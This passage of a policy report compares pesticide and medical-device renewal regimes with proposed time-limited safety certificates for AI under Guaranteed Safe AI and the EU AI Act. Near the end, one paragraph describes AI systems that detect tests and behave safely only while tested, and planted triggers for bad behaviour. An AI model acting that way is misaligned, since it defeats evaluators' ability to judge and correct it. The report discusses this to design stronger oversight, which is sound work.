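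Reviews often run late. If the delay is not the company's fault, the Commission has to extend the approval, so the ingredient stays in use. Approval of the weedkiller flufenacet was due to end in December 2013, ten years after it began. The EU did not refuse to renew it until 2025, so the extensions lasted longer than the original approval.

The EU refused to renew flufenacet partly because it counts as a hormone disruptor under criteria adopted in 2018. Neither the first approval nor an on-time renewal in 2013 could have applied those criteria, and a renewal in 2013 might have cleared flufenacet until 2028.

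The insecticide chlorpyrifos better shows what renewal can do. In 1998 a laboratory working for the manufacturer tested it on pregnant rats and their young, and reported no harm to the developing brain at low doses. Twenty years later, Axel Mie, Christina Rudén and Philippe Grandjean obtained the data and found that part of the brain was smaller in the young rats even at the lowest dose. Studies of children had also linked exposure in the womb to lower intelligence. In 2019, while assessing the renewal, EFSA concluded that it could not set a safe level of exposure, partly because chlorpyrifos might damage DNA. The EU ended the approval in January 2020, about three and a half years after the original end date.

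The largest set of numbers comes from Europe's first review of older pesticides, which ran from 1993 to 2009. About 1,000 active ingredients were on sale when it began.

| Outcome | Active ingredients |
|---|---|
| Passed | About 250 (26%) |
| Removed because companies sent no complete file or withdrew it | About 670 (67%) |
| Removed because the review did not show that they were safe to use | About 70 (7%) |

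This was a first assessment under common rules, so it probably removed more products than later renewals do. The table still shows that the number of withdrawals is a poor measure of the harm that reviews find, since roughly nine in ten of the removed ingredients were withdrawn because nobody completed the paperwork. Some companies may have expected to fail, while others probably had a safe product that earned too little to justify new studies. Critics of renewal can call the loss of those safe products a waste, and supporters can reply that regulators had no adequate evidence that they were safe.

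In November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could not grant extensions systematically and that it had to examine whether the company had contributed to the delay. Less than a month later, the Commission proposed abolishing most of the expiry dates.

### The dispute over unlimited pesticide approvals

The European Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 could let all but the most hazardous pesticide ingredients stay approved indefinitely. Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* explains that regulators would instead carry out targeted reviews when specific concerns arose. The Commission argues that this would let regulators concentrate on the riskiest substances and cut administrative costs by about 25–35%.

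The European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements* gives expected annual savings of €661 million for public authorities and €335.6 million for businesses from 2027. These figures cover a package of ten measures on food and feed, so pesticide renewals account for only part of them. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the argument for concentrating on the riskiest substances, because governments would not save any money they spent on targeted reviews.

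Critics object that many pesticide harms become evident only after years of use, and that nobody might look for them without a deadline. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, argues that unlimited approval would shift the burden of proof from industry to public authorities. This seems right, because a company that supplies no evidence now loses its approval at the end date. Without one, it would keep the approval until an authority had enough evidence to open a review.

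The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, broadly welcomed the package but wanted stronger triggers for review. It asked in its opinion, *Food and feed simplification omnibus* (2026), that EFSA be able to call for a reassessment itself, instead of leaving this to the Commission and member states, and that EFSA be free to use the latest research in the reassessment. A targeted review that had to rely on the previous assessment would do little to catch a harm that assessment had missed.

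On 30 September 2026 EU member states agreed on a compromise. According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026), only low-risk pesticide ingredients would get approval with no end date. Others would be approved for 15 years at first and for 25 years after each renewal, with some exceptions. The same periods would apply to biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, while most feed additives would no longer need routine renewal.

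Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* points out that weedkillers such as glyphosate would therefore keep an end date. To make up for the longer periods, authorities would regularly check whether new findings justified a reassessment. The thoroughness of those checks matters a great deal, because an ingredient renewed in 2028 might not face another full review until 2053.

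The member states also backed a longer phase-out for pesticides that lose their approval. Companies and farmers could sell and use up these products for as long as three years, instead of 18 months. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, objected that this prolongs exposure to substances whose risks regulators have already judged unacceptable. The longer phase-out is the weakest part of the package for safety, because it adds to the response delay after a harm has been found.

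Industry and environmental groups both criticized the compromise. Industrieverband Agrar's *Omnibus X bleibt weit hinter den Erwartungen zurück* (2026), a statement by the German agrochemical industry association, called it a missed chance to cut bureaucracy. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Pesticide omnibus* (2026) called it a disaster for health and nature, and warned that a draft in the European Parliament went even further.

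Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. Fox (2026), in *MEPs pause a vote on an EU pesticides bill*, reported on 14 October that MEPs had postponed the vote without setting a new date. By then 573 scientists had asked for a pause, according to Giufrè (2026), in *Food and feed omnibus*. PAN Europe's *Experts sound the alarm* (2026), published on 24 November, adds that five UN human rights experts oppose weakening the rules. The postponement made it much harder to reach a deal by the end of 2026, as the member states had hoped to do.

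### American pesticides: a review date without an expiry date

US law requires the EPA to review every pesticide at least every 15 years, but the registration normally has no end date, so the product stays on sale if the review is late. If the review finds a problem and the company will not cooperate, the EPA must start separate legal proceedings to cancel the registration.

The EPA was supposed to finish reviewing 726 groups of older pesticides by October 2022. It missed the deadline, and Congress gave it four more years.

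The pesticide chlorpyrifos shows how much the default can matter. Campaigners petitioned the EPA to ban it in 2007. The agency ended its use on food crops in 2021 under an appeals court's order, but another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023. American and European regulators had much the same research. In Europe the approval would end unless the EU renewed it, whereas in the United States the pesticide would stay on sale unless the EPA could defend a ban in court.

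Some American pesticide registrations expire. In November 2016 the EPA began allowing farmers to spray the weedkiller dicamba over soybeans and cotton engineered to survive it. The approval would expire after two years unless the agency found the frequency of damage to other fields acceptable.

The herbicide dicamba drifts onto nearby crops, and the damage shows within weeks. In 2017 state officials investigated about 2,700 complaints, and a scientist at the University of Missouri estimated that dicamba had injured 3.6 million acres of soybeans. The EPA tightened the conditions of use and renewed the approval for another two years. In June 2020 a federal appeals court threw out the renewal because the agency had substantially understated the risks.

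Two years was plenty of time to see this harm, and the test for renewal addressed it directly. But the expiry date guaranteed only that the EPA would decide whether to renew. By then many farmers had bought the seed and planned around the product, so a refusal was more costly than it would have been in 2016.

### Medical devices: certificates that could not be renewed in time

In the EU, governments authorise organisations called *notified bodies*, many of them private companies, to check medical devices. A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years. To renew it, the manufacturer must show, partly with evidence from the device's use in patients, that the device still meets the legal requirements.

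After the EU tightened those requirements in 2017, the notified bodies could not keep up. In January 2023 the Commission counted 22,793 certificates issued under the old rules that had expired since the start of 2022 or would expire by May 2024. Manufacturers had applied for 8,120 new ones, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990. The EU responded by keeping many old certificates valid until the end of 2027 or 2028. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* notes that the EU had repeatedly extended deadlines to prevent shortages.

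The extensions were probably the right choice, since patients would otherwise have lost many useful devices for lack of reviewers. But they show that an expiry date is a weak threat when twenty thousand certificates expire together and people depend on the products, because a regulator can't credibly let them all lapse.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the five-year limit. Notified bodies would review certificates periodically and set an end date only in exceptional cases. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* gives the example of a device approved on condition that the manufacturer keeps studying it in patients. *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an official evaluation had blamed the present rules for unnecessary costs and for delays in patients' access to devices. The proposal was still before Parliament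 and the member states in March 2026.

Manufacturers had been asking for this change since at least 2023. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that someone still has to decide how often a "periodic" review should happen. Osborne Clarke (2026) reports that the proposal would also make post-market surveillance less frequent. Replacing fixed renewals with monitoring is reasonable, but harder to defend if the monitoring also becomes less frequent.

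Scheduled checks can miss fraud, as they did with the breast implants made by the French company PIP. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants or the business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after the regulator noticed an unusual number of ruptures.

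Monitoring also exposed a faulty metal hip implant, the ASR, which DePuy began selling in 2003. Joint replacement registers in Australia and in England and Wales showed that ASR patients needed repeat surgery unusually often, about one in eight within five years. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010. The registers revealed the problem because they followed nearly every patient and recorded which model each had received.

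### Does renewal or monitoring find more harm?

Nobody seems to have compared monitoring with renewal on the same products. For medicines and devices, the known cases favour monitoring. The harms of Picato, PIP implants and the ASR hip were all found through studies, incident reports or registers, not at a renewal.

Unlike patients taking a medicine, people rarely know which pesticides they have been exposed to, and doctors can't report reactions to residues their patients never noticed. Companies must report new evidence of harm, but regulators don't receive regular safety reports as they do for medicines. Renewal is often the only time anyone reviews all the evidence on an ingredient, though a review sometimes happens earlier. In 2013, the EU restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides (clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam) after EFSA found high risks to bees, six years before imidacloprid's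 approval was due to expire.

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the product. Suppose that evidence of a harm already exists somewhere, and that monitoring has a chance *q* each year of prompting a review. A renewal takes place every *V* years and always finds the evidence. If the evidence first appears at a random time between renewals, then:

average wait for a review = 1/*q* − (1 − e^(−*qV*)) / (*q*²*V*)

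Without any renewals, the average wait is 1/*q*.

| Yearly chance that monitoring prompts a review | Renewal every 15 years | Renewal every 25 years | No renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 6.3 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 5.9 years | 8.6 years | 20 years |

Abolishing renewals adds less than a year to the wait where monitoring is good, which supports the reform for most medicines, but it more than triples the wait where monitoring is poor. For poorly monitored products, the compromise of 15 and 25 years is much safer than unlimited approval, though still slower than the present rules.

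The calculation favors renewal because it assumes that reviews happen on time and reviewers never miss anything. The extensions to flufenacet's approval alone lasted longer than any average wait with renewal in the table. The wait is also counted only from when evidence exists, so the time a slow harm takes to appear adds to it.

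## What the record implies for AI safety certificates with an end date

An AI system could receive an approval with an end date in two ways. Researchers have proposed mathematical proofs that a system is safe for a limited period, and the EU AI Act provides for certificates that last up to four or five years. Either could stop a harm that people notice quickly, but would not reliably stop one that takes longer to appear than anyone has checked for.

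### A proof of safety for a limited time

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals, each with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

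In one of their examples, an AI system decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. The specification limits the risk that a sequence could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. The verifier approves a sequence only if it can show that the risk is below the limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that there is none. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In their other example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly too generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of finishing such a test without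 a failure. By the rule of three, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that even their result could stop being true if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

World models are attractive for predicting delayed harm mainly because they are fast. A trial needs 15 years to reveal a harm with a 15-year latency, but a computer may be able to run a model that far ahead in hours. Molina and Rowland did something similar on paper when they predicted ozone loss.

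Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time. When that time is up, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They argue this makes verification easier because the verifier does not have to look as far ahead.

A short deployment makes verification easier only if the harm stops when the system does. A course of DES lasted a few months, and a proof that covered only those months would have missed the cancers. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, so a careful verifier would have to look well past the shutdown date. A short deployment would then simplify verification much less than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with aircraft, nuclear plants and bridges, whose failures are usually obvious. They do not apply the history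 of slow harms to their proposal, so that inference is this report's.

### How quickly the guarantee weakens

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the chance that a world model stays right over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, it is right for *n* steps in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier has proved the system safe according to the model, the system should be safe in reality with at least that probability.

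With ε = 0.0001 a day (one chance in 10,000), the guarantee is about 86% over four years and 48% over twenty. Dividing the twenty years into five four-year certificates does not by itself change the twenty-year figure, because five periods at about 86% each still multiply to about 48%. Renewal helps only if reviewers find errors in the model and correct them, or stop the system.

The number of steps should also include the time effects take to appear. If a system runs for four years and some of its effects take another 15 years to appear, the proof has to cover 19 years, and the guarantee falls from 86% to 50%. To reach 99% over 19 years, the daily chance of error would have to be below about 1 in 690,000.

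These figures are minimums, since a model can be wrong without anyone being hurt. Nobody knows ε, which is the harder problem. Researchers can check a model's forecasts for the next month within a month, but they must wait 15 years to check its forecasts for year 15. The ozone models of 1984, for example, left out the chemistry behind the Antarctic hole.

### Dickson's objection and Ammann's reply

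Andrew Dickson criticizes these proposals, arguing that proofs apply to simplified models and not to the world, and that at best they will hold for short periods. In one of his examples, the Perseverance Mars lander, engineers proved that the software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

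Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect but argues that a model can still err on the safe side. For example, one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts.

This is a good answer, and it works for slow harms too. A virus that cannot enter human cells will not infect anyone in twenty years either, so ruling out a mechanism rules out the harm it would cause, however long the delay. But the method can rule out only mechanisms that somebody has thought of. A DNA sequence could also code for a toxin, which can harm people without infecting them. In 1930, a proof that CFC-12 would not poison people in their kitchens would have been correct, but it would not have covered the damage CFC-12 does to the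 ozone layer.

Ammann leaves open how long a period a proof can cover, and says that a shorter period makes each proof easier but means the next one is due sooner. One design pairs an advanced AI controller with a simpler, trusted controller in reserve. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the reserve controller could still return the system to safety from there. If it could not, the reserve takes over. Ammann concludes in the reply that short guarantees would still be very useful.

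This is convincing for an electricity grid, because operators can see within seconds whether the grid is stable. For slow harms, the short forecast depends on a long one, because checking that a situation is still "recoverable" means knowing what will happen if everything stops now. In 1975 that would have required a good estimate of how long CFCs stay in the air and what they do there.

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science, such as power grids and supply chains. He does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended. The approach would therefore not cover the AI products most people use directly, whose slow effects might be the hardest to trace.

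### The British programme changes direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has supported this work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned round of funding for specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved to tools for building and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The programme, which ends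 in 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

After this change, a compulsory, proof-based certificate for powerful AI looks further away, which leaves the EU AI Act as the main test of whether end dates work for AI. The change is not evidence that the proofs cannot work. Better AI may make them much easier to write, and a firewall is a sensible place to start because it has a narrow function.

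### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The Act's certificates are issued by notified bodies, the same kind of organisation that certifies medical devices in the EU. *Article 44*, as published online by the European Commission, limits a certificate to five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, and to four for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The provider can apply for further periods of the same length, each after a new assessment. If a system stops meeting the Act's requirements before its certificate expires, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

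Few AI systems will need such a certificate. Annex III covers eight areas, including hiring, education and migration. In all of them except biometrics, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems, so there is no certificate to expire. The general-purpose models behind chatbots come under a separate chapter, which has no certificates either.

Article 44 limits how long a certificate is valid but doesn't specify how far into the future an assessor must consider a system's effects. An assessor could fully comply without considering how the system will have affected its users after fifteen years.

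The Act relies on monitoring to find what the first assessment missed. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The monitoring duty is stronger than anything that applied to leaded petrol, but it is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act. It also covers the system's lifetime rather than its users' lifetimes, so a company could retire a product after five years and stop monitoring a decade before the first person fell ill.

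Providers must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them up to 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. The reporting deadlines run from the day the provider or user organisation becomes aware of the incident, so they can shorten the response delay but not latency or detection delay. Under this rule, Grünenthal's 15 days would not have started when the first affected child was born, because nobody had yet recognised a thalidomide case.

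None of these duties has a track record yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The requirements will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

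*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the postponed parts as sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 44, which sets the time limits on certificates, is in section 5 and so is not delayed, but providers have little reason to seek a certificate before the requirements apply. A four-year certificate issued on the first day they apply would expire in December 2031. By then the EU may have abolished the similar five-year limit for medical devices.

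### Four-year certificates and a 15-year harm

Suppose an AI product gains a million users a year and harms 1 in 1,000 of them, exactly 15 years after they start using it. The product might be a tutoring program that leaves some children less able to work without help as adults. Nobody has shown that any AI system causes harm after so long a delay, and ChatGPT has been public for only four years.

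The certificate lasts four years, and reviewers look only for harm that has already appeared. The product passes at years 4, 8 and 12, each time with an accurate record of no harm. The first cases appear in year 15, so reviewers could first see them at the year 16 renewal. The table compares several possible outcomes.

| What happens | Use ends | Total harmed in the end | Harmed by the time use ends | Committed harm |
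|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise the harm at once and refuse renewal | Year 16 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Tracing the cause takes three years, and reviewers act at the next renewal | Year 20 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Tracing the cause takes three years, and regulators act immediately | Year 18 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| A better model predicts the harm in time for the first renewal | Year 4 | 4,000 | None | 4,000 |
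| Only 100,000 people a year may start, and reviewers recognise the harm at once | Year 16 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 |

Refusing renewal at year 16 instead of year 20 spares 4,000 people, so requiring renewal is worthwhile, but refusal does not prevent the 15,000 cases already committed.

Shorter certificates would help a little. If tracing the cause took three years, annual renewals would end use in year 18 instead of year 20, the same year as an immediate review would. But the product would also pass about 14 renewals before the first case instead of three, and that longer record might make another renewal harder to refuse.

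The table assumes that the harm is determined when a person first uses the product, as it was for a daughter exposed to DES. If harm builds up with use, as it does with lead, withdrawing the product would also protect many existing users.

### How software differs from a drug or a chemical

Software has advantages over the earlier products. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere in a day, whereas many buildings still contain asbestos decades after the bans. The company can record who used which version, while Herbst's team had to ask mothers what they had taken twenty years earlier. It can also keep an exact copy of the model and test it again in 15 years, when researchers may know what to look for.

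These advantages mostly disappear once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, just as nobody could recall CFCs from the air. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done, such as writing code for other systems or ranking job applicants too low.

Software changes much faster than drugs do. A 15-year study would end long after the version it began with had been replaced, and small changes can make a model safer or more dangerous. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. Providers will often be able to say that an old result no longer applies. Sometimes they will be right, but people also said that older findings about asbestos factories no longer applied after the dust rules of 1931.

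How fast people take up a product matters even more. DES took more than two decades to reach a few million pregnancies, but a popular program can reach as many people in weeks. In the example above, steady growth of a million users a year led to 15,000 committed cases. If all 15 million people had started in the first year, the committed harm at year 15 would have been the same, but a warning at year 4 would have spared nobody.

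Unlike a chemical, an AI system might also behave differently when someone is testing it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system could recognise features found only in tests and act safely only while those features were present, and that someone could plant a trigger for bad behaviour that is extremely hard to find. Such a system would pass every renewal that relied on the same kind of test. The nearest precedent is the breast-implant maker PIP, which always knew when its inspectors were coming. Unannounced checks on systems in real use would be harder for a system to recognise as tests, though a capable enough one might still do so.

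On balance, software makes exposure easier to end and record, but it makes slow harms harder to find before very many people have been exposed.

### Approval rules borrowed from drugs and aircraft

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for drug-style approval of the most capable AI systems, would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computation. The regulator would get involved before training began. If a model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its use and give instructions for keeping it safe.

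The proposal's best evidence is American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The proposal also cites Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed over 100 people in 1937 and led to the US drug law of 1938. The manufacturer had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity.

In both precedents, the harm appeared quickly. Doctors reported deaths from the elixir within about a month, and a plane crash is obvious at once. Regulators could therefore learn from each failure and add a requirement. The same drug laws worked much less well for DES, which the FDA approved in 1941, three years after it gained the power to review safety.

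*Certified Safe* acknowledges other problems. A developer might use a model inside the company without permission, and the regulator might slow down useful innovation. A limit based on computation might also miss dangerous models, and this risk will probably grow as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Early access to the model would still help a regulator detect delayed harm, because the regulator could require exposure records and a comparison group before the first user signed up.

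### Comparisons with asbestos and PFAS

Some writers compare AI with substances that cause harm slowly. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* likens AI to PFAS, the persistent chemicals used in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses of these chemicals to enlarged livers in rats, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay also mentions the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of AI with asbestos, which was useful, hidden almost everywhere and hard to remove.

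This comparison is most useful for showing who holds the evidence. AI companies know far more about their systems and users than anyone else does, as DuPont knew more about PFAS. The essay also argues that some AI harms may build up unnoticed. For example, a job applicant rejected by a program may complain, but probably nobody will complain if the program ranks certain people slightly lower for years.

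The comparison is weaker as a prediction because it starts from substances already known to be harmful. The essay itself notes that the number of chemicals to regulate is limited, while AI models keep multiplying and changing, and that restricting a system that produces text raises questions of free expression. AI also has no known equivalent of a fibre that stays in the lung for forty years.

A 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, known as the Red Book, separated the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it. The same distinction would be useful for AI certificates. Scientists can estimate how often a world model is wrong, but the public and its representatives should decide whether an 86% guarantee is good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want society to decide the acceptable level of risk.

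### Making an end date useful

The earlier histories suggest how to design a better certificate. The easiest improvement would be to state the verification horizon next to the expiry date, so that nobody assumes a certificate valid for four years is based on four years of checking. But stating the horizon is not enough. The 1926 report on leaded petrol openly stated its two-year limit, yet the research it called for never took place under independent control.

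Certificates should therefore come with money for follow-up. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but a provider may close down, lose interest or prefer not to know. Regulators could charge a fee at certification and give it to researchers whom the provider does not control. Those researchers should recruit a comparison group of people who do not use the product while there are still enough of them. By the 1940s, scientists studying lead would have struggled to find children with very little of it in their bodies.

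Researchers will also need to know who used which product. The registers that exposed the faulty ASR hip recorded which implant each patient had received, while many mothers never learned that they had taken DES. The AI Act generally requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is far too short for a slow harm. Researchers could learn a great deal if a trusted register recorded which product and version each person used, and when. This would be a much smaller record than every conversation, which would be a serious invasion of privacy to keep for decades.

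Limiting the pace of uptake reduces harm the most in the example, but it is also the hardest measure to defend. A cap of 100,000 users a year would cut committed harm by 90%, but for 16 years it would also keep a possibly excellent product from millions of people. Studies of faster drug approval found that delay can cause deaths. A short, staged release is more realistic. If a company chose at random who got access first, those still waiting would form a good comparison group, and a year or two would be enough to find many medium-term harms. It would not be enough to find a harm as delayed as the one DES caused, so strict caps make sense only when there is a specific reason to fear a slow and serious harm.

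Public authorities should be able to open a review at any time if a good study points to harm, without first proving that the provider broke a rule. Article 44 already lets notified bodies withdraw a certificate early, but only if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, and a system could meet all of them and still cause harm. In the example, a review triggered by evidence saved 2,000 people compared with waiting for the next renewal. The Montreal Protocol benefited from both scheduled reviews and new evidence.

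The provider should have to make the case for renewal, as Article 44 broadly requires. That burden of proof made chlorpyrifos easier to remove in Europe than in the United States. But the provider should show more than an absence of complaints. Reviewers should ask which harms have had time to appear, how many users have been followed, and for how long. Four years without observed harm are good evidence against a harm that appears within months, but almost no evidence against one that takes 15 years to appear.

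Finally, regulators must be able to refuse to renew a certificate. The EU extended thousands of medical device certificates because hospitals could not do without the devices, and schools or hospitals may come to depend on AI in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a trustworthy backup for any system that would be dangerous to switch off, such as the controller of a moving car. Similarly, if a hospital had to keep a tested alternative to its AI system ready, a regulator could let the system's certificate lapse without putting patients at risk.
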